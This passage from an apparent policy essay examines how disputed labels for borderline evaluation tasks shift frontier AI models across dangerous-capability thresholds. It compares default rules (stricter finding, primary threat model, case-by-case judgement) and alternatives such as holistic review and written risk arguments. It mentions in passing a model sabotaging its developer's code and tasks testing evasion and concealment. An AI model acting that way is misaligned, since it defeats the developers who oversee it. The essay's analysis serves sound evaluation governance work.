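If the threshold is 60 per cent, the model crosses it however the borderline tasks are filed, so nobody needs to settle the labels before acting. If the threshold is 75 per cent, the model stays below it under every filing. If it is 70 per cent, the result depends on the labels, and the developer should escalate the case.

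The developer doesn't need to list all the filings to find the range. If the model passes c of n core tasks, and passes p borderline tasks and fails f, then:

lowest rate = c / (n + f)

highest rate = (c + p) / (n + p)

The full table is still useful because it shows what the dispute is about. With a cut of 70 per cent, the model is over in only 4 of the 16 filings, all of which leave out the failed task. If the arbiter finds that this task belongs in the category, the model is below the cut however the other three are filed. Some filings are much better supported than others, so 4 in 16 does not mean a 25 per cent chance that the model is dangerous.

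A filing is defensible only if it treats similar tasks alike. If the failed task and one of the passed tasks both test evasion, and the rules give no reason to separate them, both must be counted or both left out. That leaves 8 possible filings, only one of which crosses 70 per cent. Without this requirement, someone could count the evasion task that the model passed and drop the one it failed.

The escalation could also include more testing. If the developer added 12 core tasks and the model again passed two thirds, the range would narrow to between 64 and 70.4 per cent, and its top would still just reach the cut. With 36 added core tasks and the same pass rate, the range would be 65 to 69 per cent, which is below the cut however the borderline tasks are labelled.

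The check covers only uncertainty about how to file tasks. A pass rate based on 12 tasks has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so even whether it falls above or below the 60 per cent cut could be due to chance. The check is also harder to apply when the threshold is described in words rather than set as a number. The committee could then ask whether its conclusion would change if each disputed task were ignored or moved to the other category.

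A report on the example might read, "The score is 62 to 73 per cent, depending on four disputed tasks. The cut is 70 per cent, and the result depends mainly on task 14." This is one line longer than a single score and shows readers that the decision was close. The Forum mentions reviewers who identify when different approaches might lead to different conclusions, so some developers may already have people who could do this. Signatories to the Code must also build in a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in their assessments. It is fairly natural to infer that this uncertainty includes disagreement over labels.

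### What should happen when the labels decide the result?

Sometimes a developer must act before anyone has settled the dispute, so it needs a default rule. There are at least three candidates.

| Default | Result in the example, with a cut of 70% | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the stricter finding | Crossed | Restricts some models that are not dangerous |
| Use the primary threat model | Depends on which tasks are mainly about this category | Discards evidence for the second category |
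| Judge each case | Depends on the committee | Hard to predict or check, and open to pressure |

OpenAI already does something like taking the stricter finding, though the uncertainty is about a model's level, not about labels. With Astra, it announced tighter controls the day after concluding that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity. Testing was still under way, and Astra later turned out to be Critical.

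A needless restriction on a cyber model can keep defenders from finding and fixing flaws. The Frontier Model Forum says that firms must weigh these benefits because many cyber capabilities help both attackers and defenders. Needless limits on a biology model could slow medical research. The Code's signatories recognise the precautionary principle, especially where poor data prevent a complete assessment, but they also recognise the value of reducing biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

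The rule of taking the stricter finding becomes stricter as the number of disputed tasks grows. If a model passes only 6 of 12 core tasks, adding 8 disputed successes raises its score from 50 to 70 per cent (14 of 20). A developer that expected this might write narrow rules or stop building realistic tasks that cover several categories. The rule should therefore apply only when the written rules leave a task's filing open.

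Filing each task under its primary threat model is quick and gives one answer. In the example, suppose two of the borderline tasks the model passed are mainly about this category and the other two borderline tasks are mainly about another. The model then scores 10 out of 14, or 71 per cent, and crosses the threshold. If the failed task and one passed task stay in the category instead, it scores 9 out of 14, or 64 per cent, and doesn't cross. The rule ignores part of what some tasks measure, which is acceptable for counting tasks but not for ruling out a danger.

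Case-by-case judgement can account for things that no rule anticipated, but it leaves the most discretion when a release may depend on the answer. The committee would also have an incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold with burdensome consequences. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic saw this incentive in its own earlier policy.

The stricter finding seems the best default for thresholds that concern severe harm, if it is temporary. The arbiter could lift it by giving written reasons or after more testing. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum estimated that a targeted assessment of a model near a threshold takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, so the delay need not be long. It also reports that some developers apply safeguards strong enough for any likely result, then continue testing alongside a limited release. Trusted defenders or researchers could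 have access in the meantime, which would reduce the disruption to useful work.

For less severe thresholds, where a wrong restriction may do as much harm as a missed danger, it could be reasonable to file a borderline task under the primary threat model by default.

### Would something other than filing work better?

One could object that filing hardly matters if experts judge the evidence as a whole, because a committee that reads everything can notice that a cyber task is also evidence of autonomy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment", and the Forum calls a holistic assessment of cumulative evidence current best practice for cyber thresholds, though neither says that filing is unimportant.

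This is a fair point against relying on averages, and a good committee would probably catch many mistakes. But a committee asking whether a model is autonomous has to find the relevant evidence among many results, which labels make easier. Labels also let outsiders check the judgement. For GPT-5.3-Codex, readers could not see how OpenAI's experts had weighed the long network attacks when judging the model's autonomy. The Forum says it is still unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold, so it seems especially important to record the evidence.

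A more radical proposal is to replace categories with one measure of general capability. No major developer seems to advocate this, but several groups use general measures for a narrower purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes deciding which systems to audit partly by how they perform on a broad suite of general benchmarks, though it acknowledges problems with any single threshold. The Forum describes using general benchmarks to screen models, because scores on them often correlate with performance in specialised areas. Models that stay well below the frontier can typically skip the full assessment.

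A general score would avoid disputes over filing, and it works reasonably well for screening, but it works worst near a threshold, where filing matters most. The Forum warns that extrapolating from benchmarks becomes less reliable there, because a small gain could represent real progress toward a dangerous ability. It also notes that models with similar general scores may differ in a narrow, risky domain. A single score also doesn't show which safeguards a developer needs. For example, filters on biology questions don't stop a model from sabotaging its developer's code.

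Anthropic offers the most developed alternative. Since version 3.0, its policy has centred on written arguments about risk instead of preset lists of controls for future models. For example, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individual users and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic found that specifying the controls in advance was "overly rigid". In 2024, it had already stopped relying on prespecified tests because they could miss new risks or be too conservative. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one.

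Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to see it more positively, largely because Anthropic must now explain its reasoning in regular Risk Reports. A written argument also suits borderline tasks, because evaluators can cite one long network attack as evidence about hacking, autonomy and concealment, and explain how much weight each inference deserves.

Anthropic's policy still uses thresholds to determine when a stronger argument is needed, and its Risk Reports must discuss whether its models have crossed them. In July 2026 Anthropic again revised its threshold for automated research, saying that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

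An argument can also leave out inconvenient evidence, and a reader who sees only the argument may not notice. Williams and Freund warn that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting, with Anthropic "grading its own homework". The policy requires outside review only in limited cases, such as when a significantly redacted report covers a model past the automated research threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. A list of tasks with their labels, results and changes would let reviewers check whether the argument covers all the relevant evidence. If Anthropic argued that a model could not act alone, reviewers could look up every task labelled as autonomy, including those its cyber team built.
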